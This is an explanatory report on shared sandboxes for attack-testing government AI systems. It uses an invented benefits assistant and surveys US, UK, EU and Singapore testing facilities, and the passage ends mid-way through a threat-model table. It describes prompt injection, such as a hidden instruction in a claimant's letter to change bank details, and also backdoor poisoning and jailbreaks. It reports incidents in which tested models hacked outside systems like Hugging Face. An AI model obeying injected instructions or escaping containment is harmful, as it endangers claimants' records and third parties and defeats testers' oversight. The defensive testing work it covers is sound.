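# Shared sandbox environments for testing AI systems against simulated attacks before government deployment

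## What a shared sandbox for attack testing is

A shared sandbox for attack testing is a protected computing environment where several public agencies and their vendors can test an AI system by attacking it before an agency uses it. Testers act as people who might want to mislead or misuse the system, such as fraudsters or people looking for personal data. Security specialists call this red teaming. The testers work on a copy of the system, with made-up records and no connection to live services, so a successful attack harms nobody. The operator is the body that runs the sandbox, as distinct from the agency that will use the AI system and the vendor that supplies it. A sandbox is shared when more than one agency or vendor can use it under common rules on access, isolation and records.

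An invented example is a benefits agency's assistant built on a large language model (a program that has learned from a great deal of text to read and write ordinary language). The assistant reads documents that claimants send in, looks up their case records and drafts changes for a caseworker to approve. Real agencies have used AI for similar work for years. *Creating an AI Testbed for Government* (Huang, 2022) reported that the US Social Security Administration was using AI tools to find people likely to qualify for benefits, and that the Department of Veterans Affairs was using AI to shorten waits for benefits. The invented assistant is also an agent, meaning that it acts in several steps through software tools. Someone who misleads it may therefore cause a case record to be altered, which is much worse than a wrong answer on a screen.

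### The parts of a sandbox

In computer security, a sandbox restricts what an untrusted program may touch. Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo (2026), in *AI Sandboxes*, use the word more broadly, for a controlled environment in which people test an AI system at limited risk, with the means to isolate it, watch it, step in and keep evidence. They write the sandbox *S* as a list of eight parts:

*S* = (*U*, *E*, *B*, *C*, *M*, *I*, *A*, *R*)

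Their own illustration is a warehouse robot on a test stand. The parts carry over to the benefits assistant without much trouble.

| Part | Meaning | For the benefits assistant |
|---|---|---|
| *U*, system under test | The model with its instructions, data sources, tools, permissions and filters | The assistant as the agency means to deploy it |
| *E*, environment | The imitation of the world around the system | A copy of the case-record system, filled with fictitious claimants |
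| *B*, boundary | What separates the test from everything else | A closed network with no path to live records or payments |
| *C*, controls | The inputs and disturbances that testers can vary | Uploaded documents, caseworkers' requests, the contents of records |
| *M*, monitors | What measures behaviour during a run | Logs of every lookup and every drafted change |
| *I*, intervention | The means of stopping or limiting a run | A switch that cuts off the assistant's tools |
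| *A*, records | The evidence that survives for review | Software versions, attacks tried, full traces, failed runs included |
| *R*, remaining risk | What the test left uncovered or uncontrolled | Languages nobody tried, attackers with inside knowledge |

On this definition, the sandbox is the whole experiment around the system, and the isolated machine that hosts it is only one component. If another component is missing, the results may be unusable. In the robot example, losing a calibration file can mean that an otherwise complete record of forces supports no claim about safe contact. Similarly, if a log shows that an attack on the assistant failed but doesn't record which version of the filter was running, the agency can't tell whether the version it is about to deploy would have stopped the attack.

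Singh and colleagues built the framework from 169 published sources and ran no new experiments. Much of it concerns robots and industrial equipment. It is best read as a checklist for reviewers, with a rule that no claim about deployment may be stronger than the weakest piece of evidence the claim depends on.

### Benchmarks, cyber ranges and regulatory sandboxes

A benchmark uses a fixed task, data set and scoring method to compare systems on one narrow property. It is easy to repeat, but it leaves out most of what surrounds a deployed system. A model might score well on a benchmark of hidden instructions and still fail inside the benefits assistant, where it has tools and permissions that were not part of the benchmark. A cyber range is closer to real deployment. It is a contained network where people practise attack and defence and record what happens, and an AI sandbox may well be built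 on one. However, ranges were developed for networks and conventional software, so a range alone doesn't provide a faithful copy of the agency's AI system or a way to judge whether a drafted change to a case record was correct.

The regulatory sandbox causes more confusion, because it shares the name but is mainly a legal arrangement. Under Article 57 of the EU AI Act, *AI regulatory sandboxes*, a provider agrees a plan with the competent authority, then develops and tests its system under supervision for a limited time. If the provider keeps to the plan and follows the authority's guidance in good faith, the authorities cannot fine it for infringing the Act, though it stays liable for damage to third parties. At the end, the authority issues an exit report and, if the provider asks, written proof of the activities carried out. Every member state must have at least one such sandbox running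 by 2 August 2027. *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), by the law firm Lewis Silkin, lists this deadline among the changes the Omnibus made to the Act.

Article 57 does not require anyone to attack the system. A provider could leave with its paperwork in order without learning how its system responds to hidden instructions. The bodies that check compliance must take the paperwork "positively into account". But according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission closes consultation on draft implementing regulation on artificial intelligence regulatory sandboxes*, the draft rules the Commission consulted on in December 2025 gave neither document the legal effect of a declaration of conformity. Singh and colleagues consider mistaking participation for technical validation the typical failure of regulatory sandboxes.

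American defence law gives the term another meaning. *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1534* (2025), a December 2025 statute in AGORA's archive of AI laws, defines an AI sandbox as a secure, isolated environment where staff of any skill level can experiment with AI tools without affecting operational systems. Such a sandbox is mainly for trying out AI. It could host attack tests, but having one does not mean an agency has run any.

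### Attacking an AI system, and letting one attack

In attack testing, the AI system is the target, though the term is easy to confuse with exercises in which the AI does the attacking. In those exercises, testers give a model simulated targets and measure how far it gets, to learn how much damage it could do in the wrong hands. A common format is capture-the-flag, in which the player has to break into a practice system and retrieve a hidden piece of text.

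The two exercises call for different settings. The benefits agency wants to know whether its assistant can withstand attacks as deployed, with every filter switched on. Teams that measure hacking ability sometimes deliberately lower the safeguards to see the underlying capability, as OpenAI (2026) explained in an August statement. A result from one exercise can't substitute for a result from the other, because a model too weak to break into anything may still follow an instruction hidden in a claimant's letter.

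Tests of hacking ability are still relevant here because they need the same kind of isolated facility and have produced the best-documented cases of tests affecting outside systems. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test, as Fortune reported in *OpenAI says AI models escaped control, hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Anthropic then reviewed more than 141,000 of its own test runs and found that three of its models had compromised systems at three organisations, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). In tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute, models took 19 actions aimed at hacking third parties, although the testers had deliberately given them internet access, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking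 during testing* (2026). An attacker's instruction could also lead a benefits assistant to try to escape its sandbox, even though nobody would ask it to look for targets, so the sandbox must be able to contain the system being tested.

### The main attacks

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), sets out a standard vocabulary for attacks on AI. Five of its terms are enough to follow how a system like the benefits assistant is tested.

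A misleading input, or adversarial example, is an input that an attacker has altered to make a trained model misclassify it or make another error. For example, a claimant might retouch a scanned payslip so that document-sorting software classifies it as a different form.

Poisoning happens earlier, during training, and requires control over some of the training data or the training process. A fraud ring might file harmless-looking claims for a year so that a fraud detector retrained on them learns to accept claims that fit the ring's pattern. Backdoor poisoning is especially hard to test for because the model behaves normally until an input contains the attacker's chosen pattern, so a test that never includes that pattern will miss the backdoor.

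Extraction means getting private data out of a model. In the narrow sense, an attacker prompts the model until it reproduces something from its training data. For example, a stranger might question a tax authority's chatbot until it gives out a taxpayer's address from old correspondence. Vassilev and colleagues also count it as a privacy compromise when a model exposes information it can access while in use. This seems to be the larger worry for the benefits assistant, which opens case records all day, whether or not it was trained on any of them.

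A user jailbreaks a model by getting it to do something its safeguards are meant to prevent. For example, a resident might get a city's public chatbot to draft a forged permit.

Prompt injection exploits the way such systems combine trusted instructions and untrusted material, such as the agency's rules and a claimant's letter, into a single input. The model cannot reliably tell which parts it should obey. A medical letter sent in with a claim might contain a hidden instruction to change the bank account on file. If the assistant follows it, the attacker has hijacked the assistant. Vassilev and colleagues call this form indirect because the attacker controls something the model reads and never has to interact with the model directly. They use "direct" for injections that the user types in. Unlike in a jailbreak, where the user is the attacker, the user in an indirect injection, here the caseworker,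 is among the people deceived and sees only a tidy draft awaiting approval.

### The case for sharing, and against it

Proposals for a common government facility date back to at least January 2022, when Huang called in a memo for a federal testbed at NIST for AI that the government buys to serve the public. Huang argued that the United States had no uniform method or infrastructure for checking whether such systems were secure and robust. Agencies would submit information on each model, including its purpose, maker and training data. A team including engineers, lawyers and anthropologists would choose the tests case by case and issue a "report card" covering the method, the results and the ways the model could malfunction.

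A bill followed in October 2023. It called for NIST and the Department of Energy to develop testbeds together, with classified ones where necessary, according to Senator Luján's office in *Testing and Evaluation Systems for Trusted Artificial Intelligence (TEST AI) Act* (2023). The office claimed that the Energy Department was the only federal agency with the computing and data needed to build and test advanced AI systems, and that the department's national laboratories had the strongest technical expertise. The bill passed the Senate Commerce Committee but stalled before a floor vote, according to CDO Magazine (2025). Senator Durbin's office (2025) announced the bill's reintroduction in May 2025. The new version, listed as introduced in PolicyRisk's *TEST AI Act of 2025* (2025), would give NIST two years to develop testbeds and demonstrate measurement standards.

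The shortage of testing expertise still seems the best reason to share a sandbox. Few people can attack an AI system well, and fewer also know the conventional software around it. *AI Integrity* (2026), a proposal for government-led red-team exercises at leading AI companies, treats teams with deep expertise in both required fields as so rare that it splits the exercise between specialist teams. If the Energy Department was the only agency equipped for advanced testing, a small benefits agency could not have done it alone. Neither Huang nor Luján's office explicitly said that sharing would help small agencies, but it follows from what they did say.

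They did not make a cost argument either. Congress came closer in the defence statute, which sets up a task force to pool common requirements for AI sandboxes and save money through department-wide licences and contracts. The statute includes no estimate of the savings.

A shared sandbox produces comparable results only if its users agree on which systems should face the same tests. If one team tests two vendors' benefits assistants on the same fictitious cases, the agency can compare the results. But Huang rejected any uniform set of tests or metrics, because AI systems differ so much in what they do and whom they affect. Without uniform tests, a report card gives agencies a common format, but they can't compare the scores of, say, a benefits assistant and a guide to national parks. The reintroduced bill, by contrast, leans towards common standards of measurement.

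Sharing a sandbox carries the risk that one mistake affects everyone who uses it. Anthropic's three incidents happened in tests run with an outside firm, Irregular, and Anthropic blamed a misunderstanding with a testing partner that left the environment connected to the internet. Meta also had an incident, which it attributed to a misconfiguration by Irregular, as Tom's Guide reported in *AI agents are going rogue*. These incidents don't establish that every agency should build its own sandbox, since the Hugging Face breach began in a test environment that OpenAI ran itself. Separate sandboxes would limit how far each error spreads, but errors could then occur at more facilities.

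Vendors that use the same sandbox repeatedly may also learn its tasks and scoring, so a rising pass rate may reflect familiarity more than security. Singh and colleagues recommend private or rotating test sets and limits on repeat submissions, but they concede a tension between secrecy and reproducibility. Outsiders cannot easily check a result if the operator keeps the test secret, and changing the test every few months loses some of the comparability that justified sharing the sandbox.

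Users who share processors, storage or a network may also be able to read one another's data or spoil one another's results. Attack-testing sandboxes hold unusually sensitive material, such as a vendor's confidential instructions or a list of unfixed weaknesses. Using dedicated hardware for sensitive runs reduces the risk of leakage but gives up some of the savings from sharing. Singh and colleagues warn that even with dedicated hardware, an operator using a commercial cloud may not see enough of the provider's internal workings to rule out leakage.

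## Which government testing facilities exist and when testing is required

The US government doesn't appear to run any facility where an ordinary civilian agency can have a finished AI system tested against simulated attacks before launch. The Department of Energy has a testbed for attacking AI models, but built it for the energy sector. A platform called USAi is open to every federal agency, but it is mainly for trying out and comparing models. The government's main AI testing centre concentrates on the newest models from large developers and on threats to national security. An agency about to deploy a benefits assistant would therefore probably have to run the attacks itself or hire specialists, perhaps using free software from NIST. Federal rules require agencies to test many such systems before use, but let each agency decide whether to include simulated attacks.

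### The Energy Department's testbeds

Of the facilities now open, the Mjölnir AI Testbed is the closest to a shared sandbox for attack testing. The Energy Department's cybersecurity office and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory launched it in April 2026. According to the department's *CESER and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory Launch AI Testbed* (2026), it is meant for utilities, grid operators, technology vendors, national laboratories, research institutions and "other qualified organizations". The department doesn't define "qualified", so a benefits agency would have to ask whether it could use the testbed.

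A user uploads an AI model to the testbed and runs a variety of attacks on it. The results indicate how likely the model is to behave incorrectly or unsafely or to expose sensitive data, and how it copes with failures and compromises. The testbed measures these weaknesses numerically, so users can see which of several models is most robust and by how much. For example, a utility choosing between two models that forecast electricity demand could run the same attacks on both, which is more useful than comparing separate test reports from the two vendors.

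Mjölnir tests the model that the user uploads. This may be enough for a forecasting model, but it would leave out the benefits assistant's tools and permissions.

In July 2026 the same office and laboratory announced an extension, Stormbreaker, for language models and agents. The Department of Energy's *CESER Releases New Testbed to Advance LLM and Agentic AI Evaluation* (2026) explains that an agent's performance depends on its instructions, prompts, tools and surroundings as well as its model, whereas a traditional benchmark varies only the model. Stormbreaker lets users change one or more of these components in a controlled experiment and measure the effect. The benefits agency could run the same attack twice, once with the assistant able to alter bank details and once without, to see how much harm that permission adds. Users can also make a scenario steadily harder until the model fails.

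Both methods would suit attack testing, but Stormbreaker's stated purpose is broader. The department wants operators to learn how well AI can help defend a power system and how an attacker could use AI against one. Unlike the Mjölnir announcement, Stormbreaker's doesn't describe attacks on the agent itself, so a vendor should ask whether they are included before arranging a demonstration. Neither announcement gives prices, waiting times or test results.

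Other laboratories do similar work inside research projects. NLR, a national energy laboratory, red-teams AI models in its ARIES cyber range for a project on detecting attacks on solar panels, batteries and other small power sources. A vendor could approach NLR as a research partner, but that differs from uploading a model to a standing service.

### Software for running attacks in-house

An agency with its own technical staff can use Dioptra, free test software from NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence. The agency installs the software on its own machines, supplies its own model and keeps the results. Dioptra is not a testing facility, and NIST staff do not examine the system.

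Dioptra's main purpose is to make large numbers of experiments manageable. A defence that stops one attack on one model may fail against another attack or on another model, so testers have to try many combinations. Ten attacks, five defences, four models and three sets of data make 600 combinations. NIST's *Motivation*, part of the software's documentation, describes a modular design in which researchers can swap each of these in and out and track what they ran. A NIST spokesperson told SC Media for *NIST releases open source platform for AI safety testing* that the version released in July 2024 also records the origin of every element of an experiment so that others can repeat it. That record may be the most valuable part for a shared sandbox, because another agency could repeat the test on its own copy of the system.

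NIST expects developers to use Dioptra while building a system, buyers while acquiring one and auditors afterwards, and it lists red teaming among the intended uses. However, the documentation concentrates on predictive AI, such as software that classifies images, and on three kinds of attack: misleading inputs, poisoning, and attempts to extract training data or the model's parameters. That suits the benefits office's document-sorting software quite well, but the assistant less well, since prompt injection isn't one of the three. The agency may have to build those tests itself, and would also have to supply the closed network and the fictitious case records.

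Using Dioptra requires some expertise. In *Lantern*, Young, Brogan and colleagues (2025) argued that most existing tools measured robustness across whole data sets, and that people without specialist training had little to help them design a single attack for a realistic situation. They built an interactive workbench for designing such attacks. Such a tool could help caseworkers, who know which documents claimants try to falsify but have never attacked a model.

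### Platforms for comparing models

USAi is the easiest of these facilities for a federal agency to access. The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and runs shared services for the rest of the government, offers it free to all federal agencies. At launch, GSA described it as a secure cloud platform where staff can use chat, code-writing and summarising tools, compare the strengths and limits of different AI systems, and track their usage on dashboards before deciding what to buy. Agencies try the models GSA provides. The launch announcement does not mention attack testing or a way to bring in a vendor's finished product.

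A March 2026 agreement may change this. Under it, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a unit of NIST that evaluates advanced models, will help GSA and other agencies develop ways to evaluate performance, security and functionality in USAi users' daily work. NIST's *CAISI signs MOU with GSA to boost AI evaluation science* (2026) promises guidelines for assessing systems before deployment and tools for measuring them afterwards. FedScoop's *GSA, NIST team up to evaluate AI before agency deployments* adds that GSA and NIST plan checklists that other agencies can adopt.

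"Security" could include attack tests, but neither body committed to any. A GSA spokesman didn't respond when FedScoop asked what the current evaluation practices were, how models would be scored and whether GSA would publish the assessments. An agency can use USAi to find out which model summarises a medical letter best, but until GSA answers those questions, it shouldn't assume that anyone has checked whether the model obeys instructions hidden in the letter.

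NIST's AI Technology Evaluation (AITE) addresses a different weakness of shared testing, which is that vendors can train their models on the test data. NIST prevents this by keeping the data to itself. In a July road map, NIST (2026) describes two ways to take part. A data provider contributes an unpublished data set and a task, and learns how leading models perform on it. A model provider submits a model and learns how it compares with others on the same data. Anyone who accepts the rules can take part, and NIST tests models in the order they arrive. It posts each model's name, scores and margins of uncertainty on a public leaderboard, which gives vendors with weak products some reason to stay away.

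AITE has no attack tests, and it is still very small. It began with results from a single model on three tests, which covered quantum dots (tiny semiconductor devices), genomics data and events in videos. NIST hopes to reach hundreds of tasks. The benefits agency could submit invented claim letters to find out which models read them most accurately, but it should be careful about submitting real data. NIST promises in its *FAQs* to protect submissions as controlled unclassified information, the government's label for sensitive material that isn't secret, but the road map lists adequate security for operational data of that kind among the programme's eventual aims. NIST also warns against expecting similar performance on new data and tasks.

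### CAISI, TRAINS and the classified assessment

CAISI also tests models directly, under voluntary agreements with five developers. Cybersecurity Dive reported in 2026 that CAISI would evaluate new models from Google, Microsoft and xAI before release to check whether their capabilities pose cybersecurity risks. Anthropic and OpenAI had signed earlier agreements that gave NIST access to their major new models before and after release, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

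These agreements serve the developers and the national security agencies. NIST expected them to produce "voluntary product improvements" and a clear government understanding of what the models can do. An agency buying a product built on one of the models is not guaranteed access to the findings, and the Congressional Research Service noted that the two earlier agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests. It is also unclear what CAISI tests for. Devin Lynch, a former White House cyber official quoted by Cybersecurity Dive, argued that such assessments are only as good as their assumptions about attackers, and that CAISI should publish what it is looking for.

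CAISI chairs an interagency group called TRAINS, short for Testing Risks of AI for National Security, which pools staff and equipment for this work. Its founding members in November 2024 were:

- the Defense Department, including its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office and the National Security Agency (NSA)
- the Energy Department and ten of its national laboratories
- the Department of Homeland Security, including its cybersecurity agency
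- the National Institutes of Health

NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* says that by May 2026 TRAINS had participants from more than ten agencies, but it doesn't name the new ones. Members jointly develop tests, assess risks and run red-team exercises on subjects such as nuclear, biological and cyber threats. TRAINS shows that agencies can share scarce testers, which was the best argument for a shared sandbox. But it hasn't announced any way for a benefits agency to submit a system.

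In June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), which directs several agencies to create a classified process for measuring how capable AI models are at hacking. The director of the NSA decides which models are capable enough to count as a "covered frontier model". Developers may voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. These provisions expressly do not authorize mandatory licensing or pre-approval.

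This test measures hacking ability, so the benefits agency would learn very little from it about whether its assistant can withstand attack. The agency might also never see the result, because the order provides for sharing assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate" but doesn't mention buyers. The scheme is voluntary, so the vendor's model may not have gone through it, a gap the Congressional Research Service also pointed out. The White House finalised its testing framework in August but had not released it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

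It is also uncertain how much CAISI can help other agencies. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reports that it received $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the two previous years. A House bill would provide $20 million a year, though its sponsor thought the centre needed closer to $100 million. In October the administration was planning to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, which used the centre's new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. By November it had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Agencies should probably plan without relying on the pre-deployment guidelines promised to GSA.

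### The Pentagon's sandboxes and assessments

Congress has given the Defense Department more explicit instructions. Section 1534 of the defence authorization act for fiscal 2026 is the provision that treats a sandbox mainly as a place to try out AI. It required the department to set up a sandbox task force by 1 April 2026 and to brief the defence committees of Congress on its goals by 1 August. The task force ends on 1 January 2030.

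The department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer chairs it. The other members are the chief information officers and chief AI officers of the department's main branches and commands, and the commands' directors for communications and cyber. Besides pooling requirements, the members must inventory existing sandboxes and their documentation, match those sandboxes to users' needs, and write guidance for users of every skill level. Under the text in AGORA, they must also streamline "authority to operate" approvals where possible. In these approvals, a senior official formally decides to let a system run and accepts the risk. A single approval can take 12 to 18 months, according to *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, an August 2026 commentary in War on the Rocks. With a wait that long, a sandbox might not open until the model it was meant to test is out of date.

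Section 1534 does not require anyone to test resistance to attack, and it contains little about what happens after a test. In *The NDAA*, Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) praised the section's attention to ordinary staff, who need somewhere to try things and fail, but wanted the task force to plan how to judge when an experiment is ready to leave the sandbox.

Section 1533 comes closer to that decision. It requires a separate team, under the same officer, to write a standard framework for assessing AI models, with test procedures, performance standards and security requirements. AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533 ("Artificial intelligence model assessment and oversight")* (2025) gives four deadlines:

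| Deadline | What the department must have done |
|---|---|
| 1 June 2026 | Set up the team |
| 1 January 2027 | Named the organisations that lead on each area of AI use |
| 1 June 2027 | Finished the framework |
| 1 January 2028 | Assessed all its major AI systems |

A "major" system must have at least 500 users in the department each year, support military operations or other departmental functions, and be tied to an information system whose failure or compromise would be serious. Basumallik and colleagues object that some of the most powerful systems may have only a few users and so not require assessment. They also doubt that a framework due 18 months after the law passed can keep up with new models, which are released many times a year.

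For anyone planning a shared sandbox, the most useful part of section 1533 may be the clause requiring the framework to include procedures for the department to rely on other executive agencies' assessments. If a civilian sandbox tested a model thoroughly and kept good records, the Pentagon could use that work to meet its own requirements. The clause doesn't oblige civilian agencies to accept the Pentagon's assessments.

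Other sections of the same act address attacks on AI more directly. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026), section 1512 requires a security policy that addresses data poisoning, jailbreaks and unauthorised access, and section 1507 prevents the department from abolishing certain red teams without a certification to Congress. Section 1513 requires the department to write AI security standards that cover tampering and other threats, and to apply them to contractors.

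The clearest public plan for attack testing came from the Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology for the military. In March 2026 it asked companies for a shared test system that could take any vendor's AI. *Pentagon seeks system to ensure AI models work as planned* (Peck, 2026) reported that the system must run automated attacks, simulate degraded networks, and compare people working alone, AI working alone and the two together, without favoring any vendor's design. This would be close to the sandbox that the benefits agency needs, but it was only a request for proposals. In August, War on the Rocks argued that no part of the Pentagon could yet independently evaluate generative AI on the scale required, and that the department relied on benchmarks supplied by vendors. The Pentagon office that oversees operational testing lost roughly half its staff in 2025.

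There is little public evidence of what the sandbox task force had delivered by late 2026. The task force's chair heads a Pentagon office that was renamed the Super Intelligence Office in November. In the announcement, reproduced by Soldier Systems Daily (2026), the Pentagon promised that existing programmes, solicitations and partnerships would continue, but did not mention the task force. A week later, Vincent (2026) reported in *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* that the office's website named only two officials and that spokespeople had given no updated information about the office's structure.

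The task force may have done work it hasn't made public. The law requires a briefing to Congress but no public report, and the task force has to share its inventory only with users inside the department. The assessment framework isn't due until June 2027, so it wasn't late in 2026. Still, a vendor looking for the right Pentagon sandbox had less public information in November than before the office changed its name.

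### Britain, the European Union and Singapore

The UK's AI Security Institute, part of the British government, is the nearest foreign equivalent of CAISI. It tests frontier models, mostly by agreement with their developers. Its work includes testing how well models can hack and attacking the safeguards meant to stop them from helping with dangerous tasks. NIST lists a joint assessment by CAISI and the institute of the Kimi K3 model's cyber capabilities. The institute also publishes Inspect, free software for building and running tests. A British benefits agency could use Inspect to test its own assistant, but it would still need its own testers because the institute doesn't routinely test departments' finished products.

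The EU's regulatory sandboxes are open to companies and public bodies that develop AI systems, and they cover whole systems. Member states must have one running by August 2027, a year later than the original Act required. A developer that wants attack tests should include them in the plan it agrees with the authority. Once the Act's testing duties for high-risk systems apply, they will bind developers whether or not they have used a sandbox.

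Singapore's Global AI Assurance Sandbox, which opened in July 2025, is more practical. The government's media and technology regulator and the AI Verify Foundation, which the regulator set up, connect organisations that have built generative AI applications with specialist firms that can test them. Tests cover the whole application in its intended use, including risks such as data leaks and prompt injection. An earlier pilot paired 17 organisations with 16 testing firms. The scheme doesn't depend on one central computing facility, so it spreads expertise and has no single point of failure. But the results are hard to compare because different firms test different applications. That may not matter much to a small agency that needs one assistant tested well.

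### When an agency must test

For most US civilian agencies, the duty to test comes from M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, an April 2025 memorandum from the White House budget office that sets minimum practices for "high-impact" AI. A use is high-impact when the AI's output is a principal basis for a decision with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on people's rights or safety. The memorandum presumes that decisions on important federal benefits meet this definition, and a system can still meet it when a human checks the output. The benefits agency's assistant will therefore probably qualify, even though a caseworker approves every change.

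Before using a high-impact system, an agency must test it in a way that reflects the results the agency expects in real use, plan how to reduce the risks, and complete an impact assessment. It must then monitor the system, train the people who run it, and give those affected a way to appeal. The agency must test the system even if the vendor refuses to hand over the model. It can send queries to the service and study the answers, or give the vendor test data and obtain the results. Agencies had a year to make existing systems comply or stop using them. The memorandum exempts some limited pilots and doesn't apply to national security systems. An agency's chief AI officer can also waive a requirement in writing for a particular use.

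The memorandum does not specifically require simulated attacks. An agency could measure how accurately the assistant reads a thousand honest letters and reasonably claim to have tested it before deployment. But some letters in real use will be dishonest, so that test would be a poor guide to the results to expect. The memorandum's wording gives agencies good grounds to include attacks but leaves the decision to them.

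The agency also needs the vendor's permission to attack its product, so the contract matters. In March 2026 GSA was consulting on a clause for AI contracts under its Multiple Award Schedule, the catalogue of pre-negotiated deals that many agencies buy from. FedScoop reported that the draft would give the government the right to evaluate the systems it buys for bias, truthfulness, safety, "unsolicited ideological content" and other factors it chooses.

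That list doesn't name resistance to attack, though "safety" or the open-ended final item could include it. The draft would also create a right to test without requiring testing. An agency buying a benefits assistant would do better to have its own contract permit attacks on a full copy of the system, require the vendor to help build that copy, and require a repeat test when the vendor changes the model.

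### The facilities compared

| Facility | Who runs it | Who can use it | What they submit | What comes back | Does it test resistance to attack? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mjölnir | Energy Department and Lawrence Livermore | Energy sector and other "qualified" organisations | An AI model | Measures of weakness, comparisons between models | Yes |
| Stormbreaker | Energy Department and Lawrence Livermore | Utilities, vendors, laboratories and others | A language model or agent with its tools and instructions | Where and why it fails | Unclear; mainly capability and reliability |
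| Dioptra | Whoever installs it | Anyone | Nothing; users test on their own machines | Repeatable experiment records | Yes, mainly for predictive AI |
| USAi | GSA | All federal agencies | Nothing; staff try the models on offer | Comparisons and usage data | No attack tests announced |
| AITE | NIST | Anyone who accepts the rules | A model or an unpublished data set | Public scores | No |
| CAISI agreements | CAISI | Five developers | New frontier models | Findings for the developer and government | Unclear; the stated focus is security risks from the model |
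| TRAINS | CAISI as chair | Member agencies | No public route for submissions | Joint assessments | Red-teams models for national security risks |
| Order 14409 assessment | Several agencies; the NSA designates models | Developers who volunteer | Models before wider release | A classified assessment | No; it measures hacking ability |
| Section 1534 sandboxes | Defense Department | Defence staff | Depends on the sandbox | Depends on the sandbox | Not required |
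| UK AI Security Institute | British government | Mostly frontier developers | Frontier models | Assessments, some of them public | Yes, for models' safeguards |
| EU regulatory sandboxes | Mostly national authorities | Developers of AI systems | A system and an agreed plan | An exit report | Only if the plan includes it |
| Singapore's assurance sandbox | Singapore's regulator and the AI Verify Foundation | Organisations using generative AI | A working application | A specialist firm's findings | Yes, where the chosen tests include it |

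## Deciding what to test and building a copy of the system

An agency should begin with the claim it wants to make when testing is over. The claim settles whom the testers imitate, what they may attack and what counts as a successful attack. "The assistant is secure" won't do, because no test could confirm it. The benefits agency could try to support something narrower:

*A claimant who can upload documents, but has no other access, cannot use them to make the assistant reveal another person's record or draft a change to another person's payment details.*

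The agency should also specify the product version, its settings and the testing effort, such as two people for two weeks. The wording of the claim determines what counts as a successful attack. This claim is about drafts, so an attack succeeds as soon as the assistant drafts a false change, even if the caseworker would have rejected it. If the agency wants to count the caseworker as a safeguard, it needs a separate claim and a test that includes caseworkers.

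OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), published in May, distinguishes three kinds of claim and recommends a different set-up for each:

- A capability claim is about what a system can do at its best. Testers should give it the tools and budget that a capable user would reasonably have.
- A comparison claim is about which of several systems does better. Testers should keep the tasks, scoring and budget the same for all of them.
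- A safeguard claim is about whether protections hold. Testers should use the strongest attack that the attacker in question could credibly mount.

The benefits agency is making a safeguard claim. If it were still choosing between two vendors, it would also need to compare their products. Using a fixed set of attacks would make that comparison fair, but the set might not include an attack that would defeat the winning product.

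OpenAI also stresses the "harness", its word for the prompts, tools, memory and control software around a model. A model that never finishes a long task in a simple harness may finish it in one that keeps track of earlier steps and retries failed actions. A test report that names only the model therefore omits much of what produced the result. OpenAI wants reports to describe the claim, the tasks, the exact system tested, the budget, the methods used to get the strongest result and the checks for misleading scores.

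OpenAI sells the models evaluated in such reports, and some of its advice serves its own interests. It asks outside evaluators of its models' capabilities to run at least a baseline test through Codex, its own coding agent. It also warns that testers with too large a budget may exaggerate a weakness. That may be true, but the agency should set the attacker's budget based on its own experience of fraud rather than let the vendor choose it.

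Bodies with no commercial interest also support the advice to start from a claim. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), written for a group of governments that includes the United States and Britain, advises evaluators to define what they are measuring and what they are leaving out before they run anything, and to test in conditions close to those of actual use. It covers automated capability tests and explicitly excludes red teaming, so it helps with planning an attack test but not with the attacks themselves. NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), a draft released in August, likewise sets out a four-stage method for building an assessment from an organisation's own objectives.

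### The benefits assistant in full

A usable claim about the system depends on a detailed description of it. In the invented example, claimants upload documents through the agency's website, and a document reader turns scans into text. A caseworker then opens the case and asks the assistant to process anything new. The assistant receives the agency's instructions, the caseworker's request and the text of the documents. Its three tools let it search for records, open a record and draft a change. The search covers every claimant in the region, because one person's claim often affects another's in the same household.

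One filter checks incoming text for suspicious instructions, and another checks the model's drafts for personal data that doesn't belong there. The caseworker sees each draft with a short explanation and approves or rejects it. If the caseworker approves it, the change takes effect and the explanation appears in the claimant's online account. The vendor pays a larger developer to use the underlying model.

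Two of these details create most of the risk of a leak. The wide search lets the assistant reach a stranger's record, and the explanation could reveal the record's contents to the claimant. Writing the description might lead the agency to restrict the search to the open case and the claimant's household, which would remove much of the risk before anyone ran a test.

### Writing the threat model

A threat model states who might attack, what they can reach, what they know and what they want. It is also worth recording the harm that would follow. For the benefits assistant, three entries might look like this:

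| | Claimant seeking a record | Claimant diverting a payment | Dishonest adviser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker | Someone with a genuine claim, perhaps the victim's former partner | A member of a fraud ring | Someone who prepares claims for other people |
| Access | Uploads to their own claim; can read explanations in their own account | Uploads to their own claim | Supplies documents for many clients' claims |
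| Knowledge | The victim's name and date of birth | The victim's name and claim number; the results of earlier attempts | Clients' details; how the agency handled earlier claims |
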